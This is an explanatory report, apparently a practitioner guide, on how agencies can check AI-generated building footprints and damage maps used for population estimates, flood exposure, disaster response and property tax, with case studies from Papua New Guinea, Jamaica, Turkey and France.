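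In some crowded rural clusters, the map had far fewer buildings than the surveyors found because clouds and smoke hid part of the images. These clusters therefore appeared to have extremely high numbers of people per hectare of roof, and the model's predictions for them were much too low.

Another 14 clusters had residents but no mapped buildings. Boo and colleagues left them out, so the published accuracy figures do not reflect them. In an unsurveyed area, the model would estimate zero people in such a place, because it multiplies the rate by the mapped roof area, which is zero.

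To test the model, the researchers repeatedly set aside a tenth of the remaining 905 clusters and predicted them from the others. The R² (here, the squared correlation between predictions and counts) was 0.79 for the number of people but 0.47 for people per hectare of roof. The lower figure is a better guide to how well the rate transfers to other clusters, because the model also uses each cluster's known roof area to predict its total population. The average error was 106 people per cluster, or about 29% of the estimate. That may be acceptable for one cluster among hundreds in a provincial total, but it is large for a team deciding how many doses to carry to one village.

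### Tests against independent counts

The first national test of a bottom-up population estimate against a later census was in Zambia, according to *Advances in small area population estimation* (Tatem, Boo and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the WorldPop research group at the University of Southampton. The 2019 estimates had a correlation above 0.95 with the 2022 census for both wards and districts. However, the correlation would still be 1 if every ward's estimate were 20% too high, so it cannot rule out a constant bias.

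The estimates tended to exceed the census counts, even though the census took place three years later, giving the population time to grow. The excess was much smaller when the researchers compared only places where the census had recorded homes, which suggests that the model had put people in shops, schools and other buildings where nobody lived. The footprints did not distinguish homes from other buildings, and the modellers had removed only footprints larger than 750 m², according to ESCWA's *Case Study*, a set of slides from a UN workshop.

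A test of top-down maps found much larger errors, in the opposite direction. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, used records of people who had to move for new dams. For 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, they compared the number of people resettled with the number that each population map placed in the area before the flooding. All five maps were far too low:

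| Population map | Bias in the reservoir areas |
|---|---|
| WorldPop | −53% |
| GWP | −65% |
| GRUMP | −67% |
| LandScan | −68% |
| GHS-POP | −84% |

Láng-Ritter and colleagues consider incomplete rural censuses the most likely main cause. But GHS-POP places people only where its satellite map shows buildings, and an earlier study found that the map detected only about 4% of rural buildings. If a map like that misses a village, the top-down method assigns its people to the nearest town.

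These results do not mean that half the world's rural people are missing from population figures. The 307 areas are not a representative sample, and 203 of them are in China, although excluding those gave similar results. Reservoirs also flood valley floors, where people may live closer together than on the surrounding hills. A map that spreads a census total evenly over both would put too few people in the valley even if that total were correct.

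The test also covers only 1975 to 2010, before today's AI footprints existed. WorldPop's underestimate shrank from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010, and newer maps may be better. A planner using one in a rural area should still compare it with local counts first.

### Papua New Guinea's missing millions

In December 2022, a newspaper reported on a leaked UN Population Fund (UNFPA) draft that put Papua New Guinea's population at about 17 million, compared with the official estimate of 9.4 million. The draft used satellite modelling, housing data and household surveys. According to The National's *Leaked report of PNG population an assumption, says Marape*, Prime Minister James Marape called the figure "an assumption" and said the real number was probably between 9 and 11 million.

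The government had a reason to dislike the higher figure, which would have cut the country's income per person by almost half. It suppressed the report, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Mapping the Unseen*. Census officials also objected that, outside the towns, a structure that looks like a house does not reliably correspond to a household. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubted the estimate too, but pointed out that the government's "gag order" made it hard for anyone to assess the method.

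About seven months later, UNFPA and the country's statistics office released a revised estimate of 11.78 million for 2021. Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues (2025) explain how they produced it in *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys*. They had population counts for 16,903 of the country's 32,100 census units, mostly from surveys done to hand out mosquito nets. They also had a satellite map of buildings, but it missed many village houses hidden by trees.

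Hidden houses raise the number of people per mapped building in the surveyed villages, and the model then applies that inflated rate to places where buildings are easier to see. The researchers therefore corrected the map first, using features such as terrain and distance from roads to predict how much building each census unit should have. They then used the corrected amounts to calculate people per unit of building. Without the correction, population estimates were higher in most provinces. Hidden houses could also help explain the 17 million figure, but nobody can confirm that without the draft's full method.

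The country held a census in 2024 and counted 10,185,363 people, according to the National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025). For the figure of 17 million to be right, the census would have had to miss at least four people in ten. The revised estimate was much closer but still well above the count, as a comparison with the regional figures in the National Statistical Office's *National Population Estimate 2021* shows:

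| Region | Estimate for 2021 | Census count in 2024 | Estimate above census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | 4.57 million | 3.63 million | 26% |
| Islands | 1.76 million | 1.48 million | 19% |
| Momase | 3.04 million | 2.75 million | 10% |
| Southern | 2.41 million | 2.32 million | 4% |
| Whole country | 11.78 million | 10.19 million | 16% |

The real gap is probably wider, because the estimate is for 2021, three years before the census. If the population grew by 2.6% a year, the office's average for 2011 to 2024, the census implies about 9.4 million people in 2021, and the revised estimate is 25% above that.

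Some of the excess may come from the mosquito net surveys. Tatem and colleagues warn that counts from such campaigns can overstate household size, because a larger family may receive more nets. The census may also have missed people. Counting ran from June to October, more than three months past its deadline, and an academic said the census did not meet UN standards, according to RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025). The true population may therefore lie between the two figures.

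The National Statistical Office had already used the higher figure, 11.78 million, as the starting point for its official planning projections, *Population Projections 2024-2050* (2023). Any ministry still using those projections should check whether the office has revised them since the census.

### Checks before using an estimate

An official can test a population estimate without understanding the model. The most useful checks are who occupies the buildings, when the images were taken, how the estimate compares with local counts, and what its published uncertainty interval leaves out.

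**Building use and occupancy.** Most footprint data does not record what a building is used for, so planners often infer this from its size. For malaria spraying in Zambia, Chamberlain and colleagues excluded buildings smaller than 9 m², which were probably toilets or grain stores, and those larger than 330 m². In a city, the same upper limit would exclude apartment blocks. A better check is to visit 100 randomly chosen buildings in the area and record how many are occupied and how many people live in each. The agency should compare the results with those from the surveyed areas, because empty or non-residential buildings bias the estimate only if their share differs between the two.

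**Image dates and displacement.** People can leave while their houses remain standing, and a new camp can hold thousands of people before any footprint map includes it. At the end of 2023, 117.3 million people were forcibly displaced worldwide, and Tatem and colleagues say that most population models do not capture such movements. The agency should list the dates of the images, the survey and the estimate, then ask local staff what has happened since the earliest date. If a flood or fighting has moved people, camp registers and recent counts are better evidence than the model.

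The agency should choose about 20 villages at random from the unsurveyed area, count everyone in them, and compare the total with the model's estimate for the same villages. If the villages are similar in size and the model's typical error for one village is 40%, the margin of error for the comparison is about 18%, which is small enough to detect a shortfall of a third. The villages should come from a local list of settlements, not from the footprint map. The counts must also be ones the model has not used. In Papua New Guinea, for example, the mosquito net counts could not serve as an independent check because the model had already used them.

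A published interval covers only the uncertainty that the modellers included. Papua New Guinea's revised estimate had a 95% interval of 11.64 to 12.03 million, but the later census count was far below it. Nnanatu and colleagues had treated their corrected building map as exact and left its uncertainty for future work. *Tackling public health data gaps through Bayesian high-resolution population estimation* describes a newer Congolese model that includes uncertainty about the buildings. The 20 village counts can also test the intervals. If only 12 of the 20 counts fall within their 95% intervals, the intervals are too narrow to plan with.

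### A national total and a village list

Some errors hardly affect a national population total but make a list of villages useless to a vaccination team. *The validity of an area-based method* gives an example from fishing communities on the Ugandan shore of Lake Victoria. Researchers estimated population from the settled area visible in satellite images and tested the results in 16 communities. The combined total was within 2.2% of the real one, but the errors for individual villages were often large. The method also gave no estimate for 19 of the 66 communities in the study.

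| Error | Effect on a national total | Effect on a village list |
|---|---|---|
| Household size varies at random between villages | Small, because the errors mostly cancel | Too many doses in some villages and too few in others |
| The map is less complete in unsurveyed areas | Large in a bottom-up estimate | Most unsurveyed villages get too few doses |
| The map leaves out one hamlet | Tiny | The team may never visit it |
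| Families have moved within the country | None | Wrong in both the old place and the new one |
| The census missed remote areas | Too low in a top-down estimate | Remote villages get too few doses |
| Footprints are a few metres out of place | None | None, if the team can still find the houses |

When a plan sets a minimum settlement size, a moderate mapping error can exclude a whole settlement. The spraying plans that Chamberlain and colleagues studied in Zambia considered only settlements with at least 25 suitable buildings. If the map shows only 18 of a village's 30 houses, the plan leaves the village out. Planners should therefore check every settlement that falls just below the minimum.

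An underestimate can also make a vaccination campaign look more successful than it was, because health officials often use the same population figure to calculate coverage. Suppose a model estimates 1,000 children in a district that has 1,500, and the team vaccinates 900. The reported coverage is 90%, but the real coverage is 60%. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?*, which tests a population map against a simulated population in Namibia, warns of this problem. A quick survey that asks families whether their children were vaccinated can reveal the gap, as long as its sample does not come from the same map.

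Tatem and colleagues suggest using the upper end of the interval to decide how much vaccine to supply. This works best with the interval for the whole district. Suppose 100 villages each have an estimate of 400 people, with an interval of 200 to 600. Adding up the upper ends gives 60,000 people. But if the villages' errors are independent, the interval for the district is only about 38,000 to 42,000. The ministry can plan for 42,000 and keep part of the supply in reserve for teams that find more people than expected. If the errors share a cause, such as forest hiding houses across the whole district, the reserve needs to be much larger.

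## Checking disaster exposure and damage maps

To estimate how many people live where a flood could reach them, a civil protection agency needs a map of buildings and a map of the hazard. An error in either map can lead the agency to count a household as exposed when it isn't, or to miss one that is. After a flood, the agency also needs a map of the damaged buildings. AI models now make these damage maps too, usually by attaching a damage label to each existing building footprint.

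### Laying footprints over a hazard map

A flood hazard map is usually a grid that gives the water depth in each cell for one simulated flood. Software lays building footprints over the grid, reads the depth at each building and counts the buildings where the water is deeper than a chosen limit. *Exposure of buildings to flood Saint Louis Senegal* applies this method to a region of Senegal. It combines footprints from OpenStreetMap, Google and Microsoft with a worst case in which heavy rain, a swollen river and a high sea occur together.

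Some tools measure water depth around a building instead of at a single point. The one in *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026) rates a building's exposure as low if the average depth in a strip of ground around it is under 10 cm and at least 90% of the strip has less than 30 cm of water.

The minimum flood depth at which a building counts as exposed can affect the total more than any error in the footprints. In a simulation of Hurricane Harvey's flooding around Houston, *AutoCF* (2026) counts 694,616 exposed buildings with a minimum depth of 15 cm but only 192,387 with a minimum of 1 m. The number of exposed people falls from about 1.84 million to 535,000, although the flood and footprints are the same. An agency should choose the minimum depth before it sees the counts and publish it beside the total.

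### When the total holds but the list changes

Suppose a river runs west to east through a town for 2 km. The flood zone reaches 100 m inland on each bank and has 20 houses per hectare, so it contains 400 houses on each side. The map places every house 5 m too far north.

On the north bank, the shift moves the 20 houses nearest the edge of the zone out of it. On the south bank, it moves 20 houses that are really outside the zone into it:

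| | North bank | South bank | Both banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses really in the flood zone | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Wrongly left out | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrongly included | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Houses in the zone on the map | 380 | 420 | 800 |

The total is exactly right, so the agency can use it to decide how many emergency shelters to prepare. But if it sends flood warnings to the houses on the list, 20 families in danger will not get one. If the town had houses only on the north bank, the total would be wrong too, by 5%.

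A shift misplaces a larger share of the houses in a narrow zone than in a wide one. A 5 m shift misplaces 5% of the houses in a zone 100 m wide, but 20% in a zone 25 m wide.

An agency can find the doubtful houses by moving the whole footprint map 5 m north, then 5 m south, and repeating the overlay each time. In this town, 80 houses would change status under one shift or the other. A clerk could check those 80 against a well-positioned image in about 40 minutes. Where the edge of the zone runs north to south, the agency should also shift the map east and west. If the footprints are all off by the same distance in the same direction, moving the whole map that distance the opposite way corrects them.

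The edge of the flood zone is uncertain too. If the flood grid has cells 30 m wide, knowing a house's position to the metre does not establish whether it will flood. Residents' memories of where the water stopped in the last flood may be better evidence.

### How the choice of building data changes losses

Location errors can send funding, as well as warnings, to the wrong places. In *Unrefined National Building Inventories Can Mislead Risk Assessments And Decisions*, Pollack, Benedict and colleagues (2025) estimated flood damage in Philadelphia twice, once with the US Army Corps of Engineers' national building inventory and once with detailed local data. They then ranked census tracts by damage, a common way to set priorities for federal disaster funding. The national inventory gave about one tract in five the wrong priority status.

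Simple fixes, such as correcting building locations, gave every tract the right status in all but one of the simulated floods. The Corps tells users to check the data before relying on it, but many studies skip that step. The inventory is not an AI footprint map, so the one-in-five figure may not apply to such maps. But like them, it covers a whole country in detail with little local checking.

In *Exposure Matters*, Lochhead, Zsarnóczay and Deierlein compared ways of compiling a building inventory to study earthquake risk in Hayward, California. The choice of data sources and how they were merged substantially changed the measured risk. The differences were concentrated in certain areas and types of building, so they would not simply cancel out in a total.

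Lochhead and colleagues also review earlier tests. In Los Angeles County, the choice of building data changed estimated losses by a factor of 2.5, and more detailed data did not necessarily make the estimates more accurate. In Seaside, Oregon, a national inventory and local tax records differed widely on individual parcels but agreed fairly well on the value, age and size of buildings across whole blocks. The national inventory still gave a lower total loss than the tax records.

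A footprint also lacks much of what a loss estimate needs. For example, repair costs depend on floor area, which depends on the number of storeys. Zhu and colleagues estimated building heights for their atlas, with typical errors of 1.5 m to 8.9 m depending on the region, or about half a storey to three storeys at 3 m per storey. Their model was trained mainly on buildings in North America, Europe and Oceania, so an African agency should check the heights against storey counts for some local buildings before using them.

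An agency without good local data can estimate disaster losses twice, using two building-footprint products that share few sources. If both estimates rank the same districts highest, the choice of product matters little for deciding where to build defences. If a district ranks high in only one estimate, someone should check its buildings first.

### Unequal coverage

Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024), in *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, tested whether building maps cover some communities better than others. They audited Google, Microsoft, Overture and OpenStreetMap data in Tanzania and the Philippines, comparing errors by wealth, population density, building size and the mix of urban and rural land. In both countries, they found the datasets less accurate than they had expected.

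One of their measures was equality of opportunity, which means that a real building is equally likely to appear on the map whichever group it belongs to, such as urban or rural. The datasets scored lowest on this measure in comparisons between urban and rural areas. In Tanzania, OpenStreetMap and Overture also scored particularly low in comparisons by population density and wealth.

Yet OpenStreetMap, along with Google's footprints scoring above 0.7, had the best combination of few missed buildings and few false ones. A map can therefore be accurate overall and still cover communities unequally. The biases also differed between datasets and between the two countries.

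Uneven coverage distorts a flood-defence budget just as it distorts a population estimate. If a town and its nearby villages have the same number of exposed houses, but the map includes 90% of those in the town and only 60% of those in the villages, a budget divided in proportion to the mapped houses gives the villages 40% of the money instead of half. The agency could correct both counts using a check sample from each place.

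### How HASTE makes a damage map

HASTE is a free web tool from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab that Robinson and colleagues designed for analysts who do not write code. A model trained on past disasters often does worse on a new one, so HASTE's main method trains a small model on images of the new disaster itself:

1. HASTE loads a post-disaster image and existing footprints, for example from Microsoft or Overture.
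2. An analyst marks some examples of damaged buildings, intact buildings and background.
3. The model learns from these examples and classifies every pixel in the image. Marking, training and reviewing take one to two hours per round.
4. For each footprint, HASTE calculates the share of pixels that the model classified as damaged. A house 10 m square covers 400 pixels in an image with 50 cm pixels, so 160 damaged pixels give it a score of 0.4.
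5. The user chooses the score above which a building counts as damaged.

HASTE also calculates the score with margins of 10 m and 20 m around each outline, because the outline may be slightly out of place or rubble may have fallen outside it.

A second, faster method uses a general-purpose vision model to turn each building's appearance into a list of numbers. The analyst labels a few buildings as damaged or intact, and a simple classifier scores the rest in seconds. In preliminary tests on past disasters, the best versions scored a damaged building above an intact one about 84% of the time with a few dozen labelled buildings per disaster.

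With either method, a house that has no footprint cannot appear in the list of damaged buildings, even if its ruins are visible in the image. Footprints from an old image can also be out of place, so the software reads the pixels of a yard or road instead of the building's.

To check the result, the analyst draws a validation sample of buildings and labels each one by looking at the image. HASTE compares these labels with the model's predictions to calculate precision and recall (here, the share of damaged buildings that the map flags). It also estimates the total number of damaged buildings, with a 95% interval.

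### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Robinson and colleagues used HASTE to map the damage around Black River and Montego Bay from satellite images:

| | Black River | Montego Bay |
|---|---|---|
| Building footprints | 110,000 | 61,000 |
| Hidden by cloud | 65,000 | 17,000 |
| Recall | 96% | 86% |
| Precision | 82% | 71% |
| Estimated damaged buildings | 31,000 | 18,000 |
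| 95% interval | 26,000 to 37,000 | 15,000 to 20,000 |

Cloud hid 59% of the building footprints in Black River. Among the buildings that analysts could see, the map missed about 4% of the damaged ones, and about 18% of the buildings it flagged were not damaged. This is accurate enough to decide which neighbourhoods to help first. But if an agency paid repair grants from the list of flagged buildings, nearly one grant in five would go to an undamaged building.

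A map can also err mainly by missing damaged buildings. In the parish of St. Elizabeth, where the team used aerial photographs, precision was 91% but the map missed 24% of the damaged buildings. An agency therefore should not assume that a new map makes the same kind of mistake as the previous one.

The estimated totals cover only buildings larger than 50 m², so they leave out many small homes. The Black River total also appears to include some buildings hidden by cloud. The estimate of 31,000 is 62% of the buildings large enough to assess, which implies about 50,000 such buildings, but only 45,000 footprints of any size were free of cloud. It is unclear how damage to the hidden buildings was estimated. If it was assumed to match that of the visible buildings, the real number could lie outside the interval.

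Analysts judged the validation samples from images, without visiting the buildings. A recall of 96% therefore means that the map flagged nearly all the buildings that looked damaged to a person, and neither the person nor the model could see a ruined interior under an intact roof. The lab did check an earlier version of the method against evidence from the ground, after a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, and found a recall of 80% and a precision of 86%.

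Damage maps also go out of date quickly. In Toamasina, Madagascar, the lab classed 55% of the larger buildings as damaged in February 2026, after a cyclone, and 43% in a smaller area of the city six weeks later. Many buildings had changed from "damaged" to "undamaged" on the map. Some owners had probably made repairs, but the change could also come from clearer images or from the model classifying the same roof differently. A family should not lose a repair grant because a later map shows its house as intact.

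### Turkish hospitals and dialysis centres

Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, tested two AI damage maps of three Turkish cities after the earthquakes of February 2023. Microsoft and its partners made one with a forerunner of HASTE, and Google and the World Food Programme made the other. The researchers checked 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres, of which only seven had serious damage.

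They reported sensitivity (also called recall) and specificity, the share of undamaged facilities that a map leaves unflagged. They first looked up each facility's own building. Then they divided the cities into cells of 0.125 km² and flagged every facility in the quarter of cells with the highest share of damaged buildings.

| Map and method | Damaged facilities found | Sensitivity | Undamaged facilities flagged | Specificity |
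|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, by building | 3 of 7 | 43% | 2 of 31 | 94% |
| Google, by building | 3 of 7 | 43% | 1 of 31 | 97% |
| Microsoft, by area | 5 of 7 | 71% | 4 of 31 | 87% |
| Google, by area | 4 of 7 | 57% | 5 of 31 | 84% |

Only seven facilities were damaged, so the 95% confidence interval for the 43% sensitivity runs from 10% to 82%. Checking areas found two more damaged facilities on Microsoft's map but added two false alarms. On Google's map, it found one more but added four false alarms. This is worthwhile if a false alarm leads only to a phone call, but not if it sends patients away from a working hospital.

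The maps did much better for hospitals than for dialysis centres. Microsoft's showed damage at all three damaged hospitals but at none of the four damaged dialysis centres, while Google's showed it at two of the hospitals and one of the dialysis centres. The researchers had judged the hospitals from satellite images, whereas a Turkish medical institute supplied information from the ground about the dialysis centres. The numbers are tiny, and dialysis centres may be harder to assess from above. But the results are also what one would expect if checking such maps against images overstates their accuracy.

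Some of the problems came from poor building footprints. In the researchers' review of 50 facilities, Microsoft's map had merged several buildings into one polygon in 13 cases. The models also missed some of the worst damage. In six of the 11 cases where a damage label looked wrong, at least one map had not flagged a building that had been reduced to rubble.

The two maps differed in their building counts, with an average of 36 buildings per cell in Microsoft's data and 98 in Google's. An agency should therefore avoid comparing the percentage of damaged buildings between cities if the figures come from different maps.

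### Damaged houses in intact streets

Damage tends to cluster, so a model can score well by relying on a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine damage models for this shortcut in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*. Every model missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact neighbours.

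To find the cause, the researchers cut buildings out of images and pasted them unchanged into other neighbourhoods. They tested seven of the models this way, on disasters other than floods. The models labelled 73% to 87% of the intact buildings pasted among ruins as damaged, but recognised only 11% to 23% of the damaged buildings pasted into intact areas.

Overall scores hide this weakness because buildings that differ from their neighbours made up only 3.6% of the test set, but such buildings can be far more common in a real disaster. After the 2023 earthquakes, 43% of the damaged buildings in the Turkish town of İslahiye stood among mostly intact ones. Field teams should therefore visit some buildings in streets that look untouched on the map.

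The usual damage scale takes a building's surroundings into account. A building with water around it counts as having minor damage even if its floors are dry, so "damaged" on a flood map may mean only that water reached the building.

### Place names in requests to AI models

HASTE's current models take only images as input. Responders have also started to try multimodal language models, which can answer written questions about an image. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 of these models on images from 43 disasters. They gave each model images of an area before the disaster, when every building was intact, and afterwards, when some were damaged.

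The researchers kept the image and the question the same and changed only one sentence, which named a place without mentioning any disaster:

| Place named in the request | False alarms on intact buildings | Real damage detected |
|---|---|---|
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| No place | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place shown, where a disaster later struck or had just struck | 12.6% | 72.7% |

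A model correctly reported no damage in a picture of Beirut's port taken before the 2020 explosion, but reported damage when the request named the port.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 images, of which 100 show damage. If the request included a disaster-linked place name, the models would on average detect about 73 of the 100 and raise 113 false alarms, so most of their damage reports would be wrong. If it instead named a place with no well-known disaster, they would raise only 23 false alarms but miss about 45 of the damaged scenes. Missed damage is the greater danger for a remote district that has never been in the news.

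The bias also affected simulated rescue decisions. The models had one team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster-linked name and the damaged site had the control name than when the names were swapped.

Adding the disaster's date to its place name raised the false alarm rate to 21.6%. Giving the models images from before and after the disaster roughly tripled the effect of the place name, even though the images let them compare the buildings directly.

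An agency should therefore leave place names, disaster names and dates out of its requests, though it can use a neutral label such as "Sector 4". It should also word the request the same way for every image. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, because models also infer a location from the image itself. When models with public weights wrongly placed an undamaged scene in a country affected by conflict, they reported damage 19.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when they placed it elsewhere.

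A stronger instruction to rely only on what the image shows cut the effect of naming the place and date from 14.5 percentage points to 3.3, but the models then detected 21.3 points less of the real damage. Their stated confidence did little to distinguish false alarms caused by the name from correct detections, with medians of 85 and 90 out of 100, respectively.

One way to focus human review is to run the model on each image twice, with and without the place name, and have a person judge the images where the answer changes. The answer changed in 16.5% of cases in the test by Chen and colleagues. As with footprints, the reviewer should look at the image before seeing either answer, and someone should check a random sample of the images where the answers agree.

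### Drone images after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Drones can fly below some of the cloud that blocks a satellite's view, and their images are about ten times as sharp. But at recent disasters, drone teams delivered up to 369 GB of images a day, more than experts on the scene could examine. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes the first use of AI to assess building damage from drone images during federally declared US disasters. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene struck Florida in 2024, the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

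The research team inspected every result by hand before emergency managers received it. At 30 seconds per building, that would take about three and a half hours. At the same speed, the 45,000 visible footprints in Black River would take 375 hours, so full inspection is practical only for small areas or for the buildings that matter most.

The inspection was worthwhile because the model made many mistakes. In tests on disasters it had not seen in training, its average F1 across five levels of damage was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Misplaced building outlines lowered the score only slightly in these tests, to 0.524, but during the hurricanes they cut performance by at least 39.1%, and someone had to move them by hand. A user should therefore check that the outlines sit on the roofs before reading the damage labels.

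Manzini and colleagues also trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies. The trainees asked whether the results would fit their existing way of working, and only one question was about how the researchers had evaluated the model. A damage map should therefore display its error rate prominently and in plain words, for example "about 2 in 10 buildings marked as damaged are not damaged". The researchers have not yet measured whether the system led to faster or better decisions.

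### From the map to the field

When a damage map arrives, someone should first check its date, the position of the outlines and how much of the area the image shows. The agency can then divide the area into cells and calculate the share of visible buildings in each cell that the map marks as damaged.

*Transforming Earth Observation (EO) Data into Building Infrastructure Data Sets*, a set of training slides for NASA by Eguchi, Amyx and colleagues (2023), recommends using data grouped by area to decide where to search, send staff and set up shelters. It advises against using this data to red-tag a building (declare it unsafe to enter), because that decision needs an engineer.

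| What the map shows | What to do at once | What to confirm on site |
|---|---|---|
| An area with many flagged buildings | Send search teams, water and shelter | Which buildings are unsafe, and who needs long-term help |
| One flagged building in an intact street | Put it on the list for an early visit | The damage, before paying a grant or ordering people out |
| A hospital or dialysis centre, flagged or not | Contact it directly | Whether it can treat patients |
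| A building that the map does not flag | Keep accepting requests for help from it | The damage, before refusing aid or declaring the building safe |
| A building marked unknown | Include it in estimates of supplies | Whether it is damaged |

The agency can act on the first row while volunteers check more images, because a team that finds an area in better condition than expected can move on. If two images of the same building give different results, the agency should keep both and visit early, as it would for a lone flagged building.

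Field teams should also visit a random sample of the buildings that the map does not flag as damaged, to estimate how many damaged buildings it misses. This works like the audit of footprints that a filter has accepted.

Teams need to record the resident's address along with the footprint when they visit a building, which is when the two are easiest to link. FEMA's *USA Structures* explains that without this link, the agency can struggle to tell which damaged house belongs to a survivor who asks for help.

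Buildings whose condition is unknown are best counted separately from intact and damaged ones. Suppose a valley has 1,000 footprints, and cloud hides 600 of them. If 200 of the 400 visible buildings are damaged, the valley could have anywhere from 200 to 800 damaged buildings. An agency that counts unknown buildings as intact will send help for only 200. If the hidden buildings were damaged at the same rate as the visible ones, the total would be 500, which is a more sensible starting point for supplies until someone can check.

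The agency should publish the number of unknown buildings separately and show them in their own colour on the map. To check them, it can look for a newer satellite image, use radar (which works through cloud) or send a drone. If those fail, it can call local leaders and visit a few randomly chosen places in the hidden area. Houses without a footprint need the same treatment, although they do not appear on the map even as unknown. Until someone has checked these homes, families in them should be able to ask for aid on the same terms as families whose houses the map marks as damaged.

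## Checking footprints used in land registers and property tax

Land agencies and tax offices use building footprints to plan surveys and find undeclared buildings, but footprints cannot show who holds a piece of land or where its boundaries are.

### What a cadastre records

A cadastre divides land into parcels, each with a boundary and a number. The number links the parcel to the rights people hold over it, such as ownership, a lease or a right to cross. Some countries keep the map and the rights in one register, while others keep them separately.

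A parcel boundary can be a line between measured points or a physical feature such as a wall. Roofs do not reliably match parcels. A farm can have five roofs on one parcel, a terrace can have one roof across ten parcels, and a vacant plot has no roof. A house also looks the same from above whether the family inside owns it, rents it or is in court over who owns it.

Being taxed for a house is weak evidence of a right to the land under it. France began its modern cadastre in 1807 as the basis for a new land tax and finished the first version only in 1850, according to Foncier & Développement (2021). A government that builds a quick tax roll from footprints should state in law that appearing on the roll neither gives nor removes a right to land.

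Even a perfect building outline does not ensure that the tax bill reaches the right person. In *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences*, a report for France's National Assembly, Pirès Beaune and Amiel (2025) found that the tax office billed the wrong household in about 394,000 cases a year between 2017 and 2024, or about 1.2% of taxpayers. These errors occurred because the property register was updated slowly after sales and inheritances, and no image could have corrected them.

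### Planning, searching and deciding

Land agencies use footprints in three ways, and an error does more harm in each row of this table than in the one above:

| Use | Effect of a footprint 4 m out of place | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning where to send surveyors | Almost none | A small sample, since the surveyors will measure on site |
| Finding unregistered buildings | The software may blame the neighbour | An official examines each case and asks the holder before acting |
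| Fixing a boundary or a tax bill | A wrong line, or a bill for the wrong person | Agreement or measurement on site for a boundary; a check of the building's area, use and holder for a bill |

In a search for unregistered buildings, an official can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes if they check it before anyone writes to the owner. But once an agency has entered a boundary in the register, officials might not check it again until neighbours dispute it.

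### A house 2 m from its boundary

*Geometric comparison of open Microsoft Building Footprints and official data* (Dawid, 2026) compared Microsoft's outlines of 220 buildings on a housing estate in Lublin, Poland, with the official register. The centres of the outlines were offset from those in the register by 3.84 m on average. Most of this offset was a shift common to the outlines, averaging 2.01 m to the east and 2.96 m to the north. The outlines were also about 27 m² too large on average.

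Suppose a house 10 m square stands 2 m south of its northern boundary. If the map shifts the house 2.96 m north, the mapped north wall falls 0.96 m over the line. If the outline is also 27 m² too large, it measures about 11.3 m by 11.3 m, and each wall moves out by about 0.63 m. The map then shows the house covering about 18 m² of the neighbour's land.

The same error can hide a real encroachment on the other side. If a house extends 1 m over its southern boundary, the map will show it 1.3 m inside it.

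An agency can measure the shared shift by comparing about 30 randomly chosen buildings with their surveyed positions. It averages the east-west and north-south differences, then moves the whole map back by those amounts. It should repeat this for each source image, because the shift may differ between images. An ordinary phone can be off by several metres, so the agency needs a survey-grade receiver to measure the reference positions.

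In Lublin, the average shifts combine to √(2.01² + 2.96²) = 3.58 m. Removing that would still leave a typical error of at least √(3.84² − 3.58²) = 1.4 m per building, or about 1 m in each direction. If these individual errors follow a bell curve, the results for many houses standing 2 m from their northern boundary would be roughly as follows:

| Map | Average position of the north wall | Houses that seem to cross the boundary |
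|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.6 m over the line | 95% |
| Shared shift removed | 1.4 m inside | 8% |
| Shared shift and average excess size removed | 2 m inside | 2% |

The correction makes the map much better for deciding which parcel a building belongs to. But at 2%, the map still wrongly shows 20 of every 1,000 such houses on a neighbour's land, and the error could be larger than 1.4 m, which is the smallest consistent with Dawid's averages. The study covers only one estate of interwar houses, so an agency elsewhere has to measure its own shift.

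A test in Portugal shows why an accurate total built area does not guarantee accurate tax bills for individual properties. *Integrating Microsoft Building Footprints and OpenStreetMap to Improve Building Representation* (Fonte, Patriarca and Duarte, 2026) compared Microsoft's data for part of Coimbra with an official map from 2007. Microsoft's total built area was only 2.4% higher than the official map's, but 21% of Microsoft's built area lay where the official map showed no building. Some of that 21% is new construction, although the study area had changed little since 2007.

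### France's search for undeclared pools and buildings

France's tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), uses AI to find property that owners have not declared. It began with swimming pools and has since added buildings. Guegan (2024), in *Using and harnessing Artificial Intelligence in the cadastre*, and Pirès Beaune and Amiel describe the procedure:

1. A model outlines pools and buildings in aerial photographs with 25 cm pixels, which the national mapping agency retakes every three years.
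2. Software tidies the outlines, corrects their position and assigns each one to a parcel.
3. The software compares the results with tax records and lists the mismatches.
4. An official examines every mismatch.
5. If the official agrees that something is undeclared, the authority asks the owner to declare it, and then taxes it.

The published error rates come from different stages of this work. The pilot covered nine French departments and led to 20,356 more pools being taxed, according to DGFiP's August 2022 press kit, *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*.

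| Published figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60% false | Automatic detections | Pirès Beaune and Amiel |
| 29% not validated | The 208,800 pools sent to officials in the national campaign, of which they validated 148,700 as taxable | Guegan |
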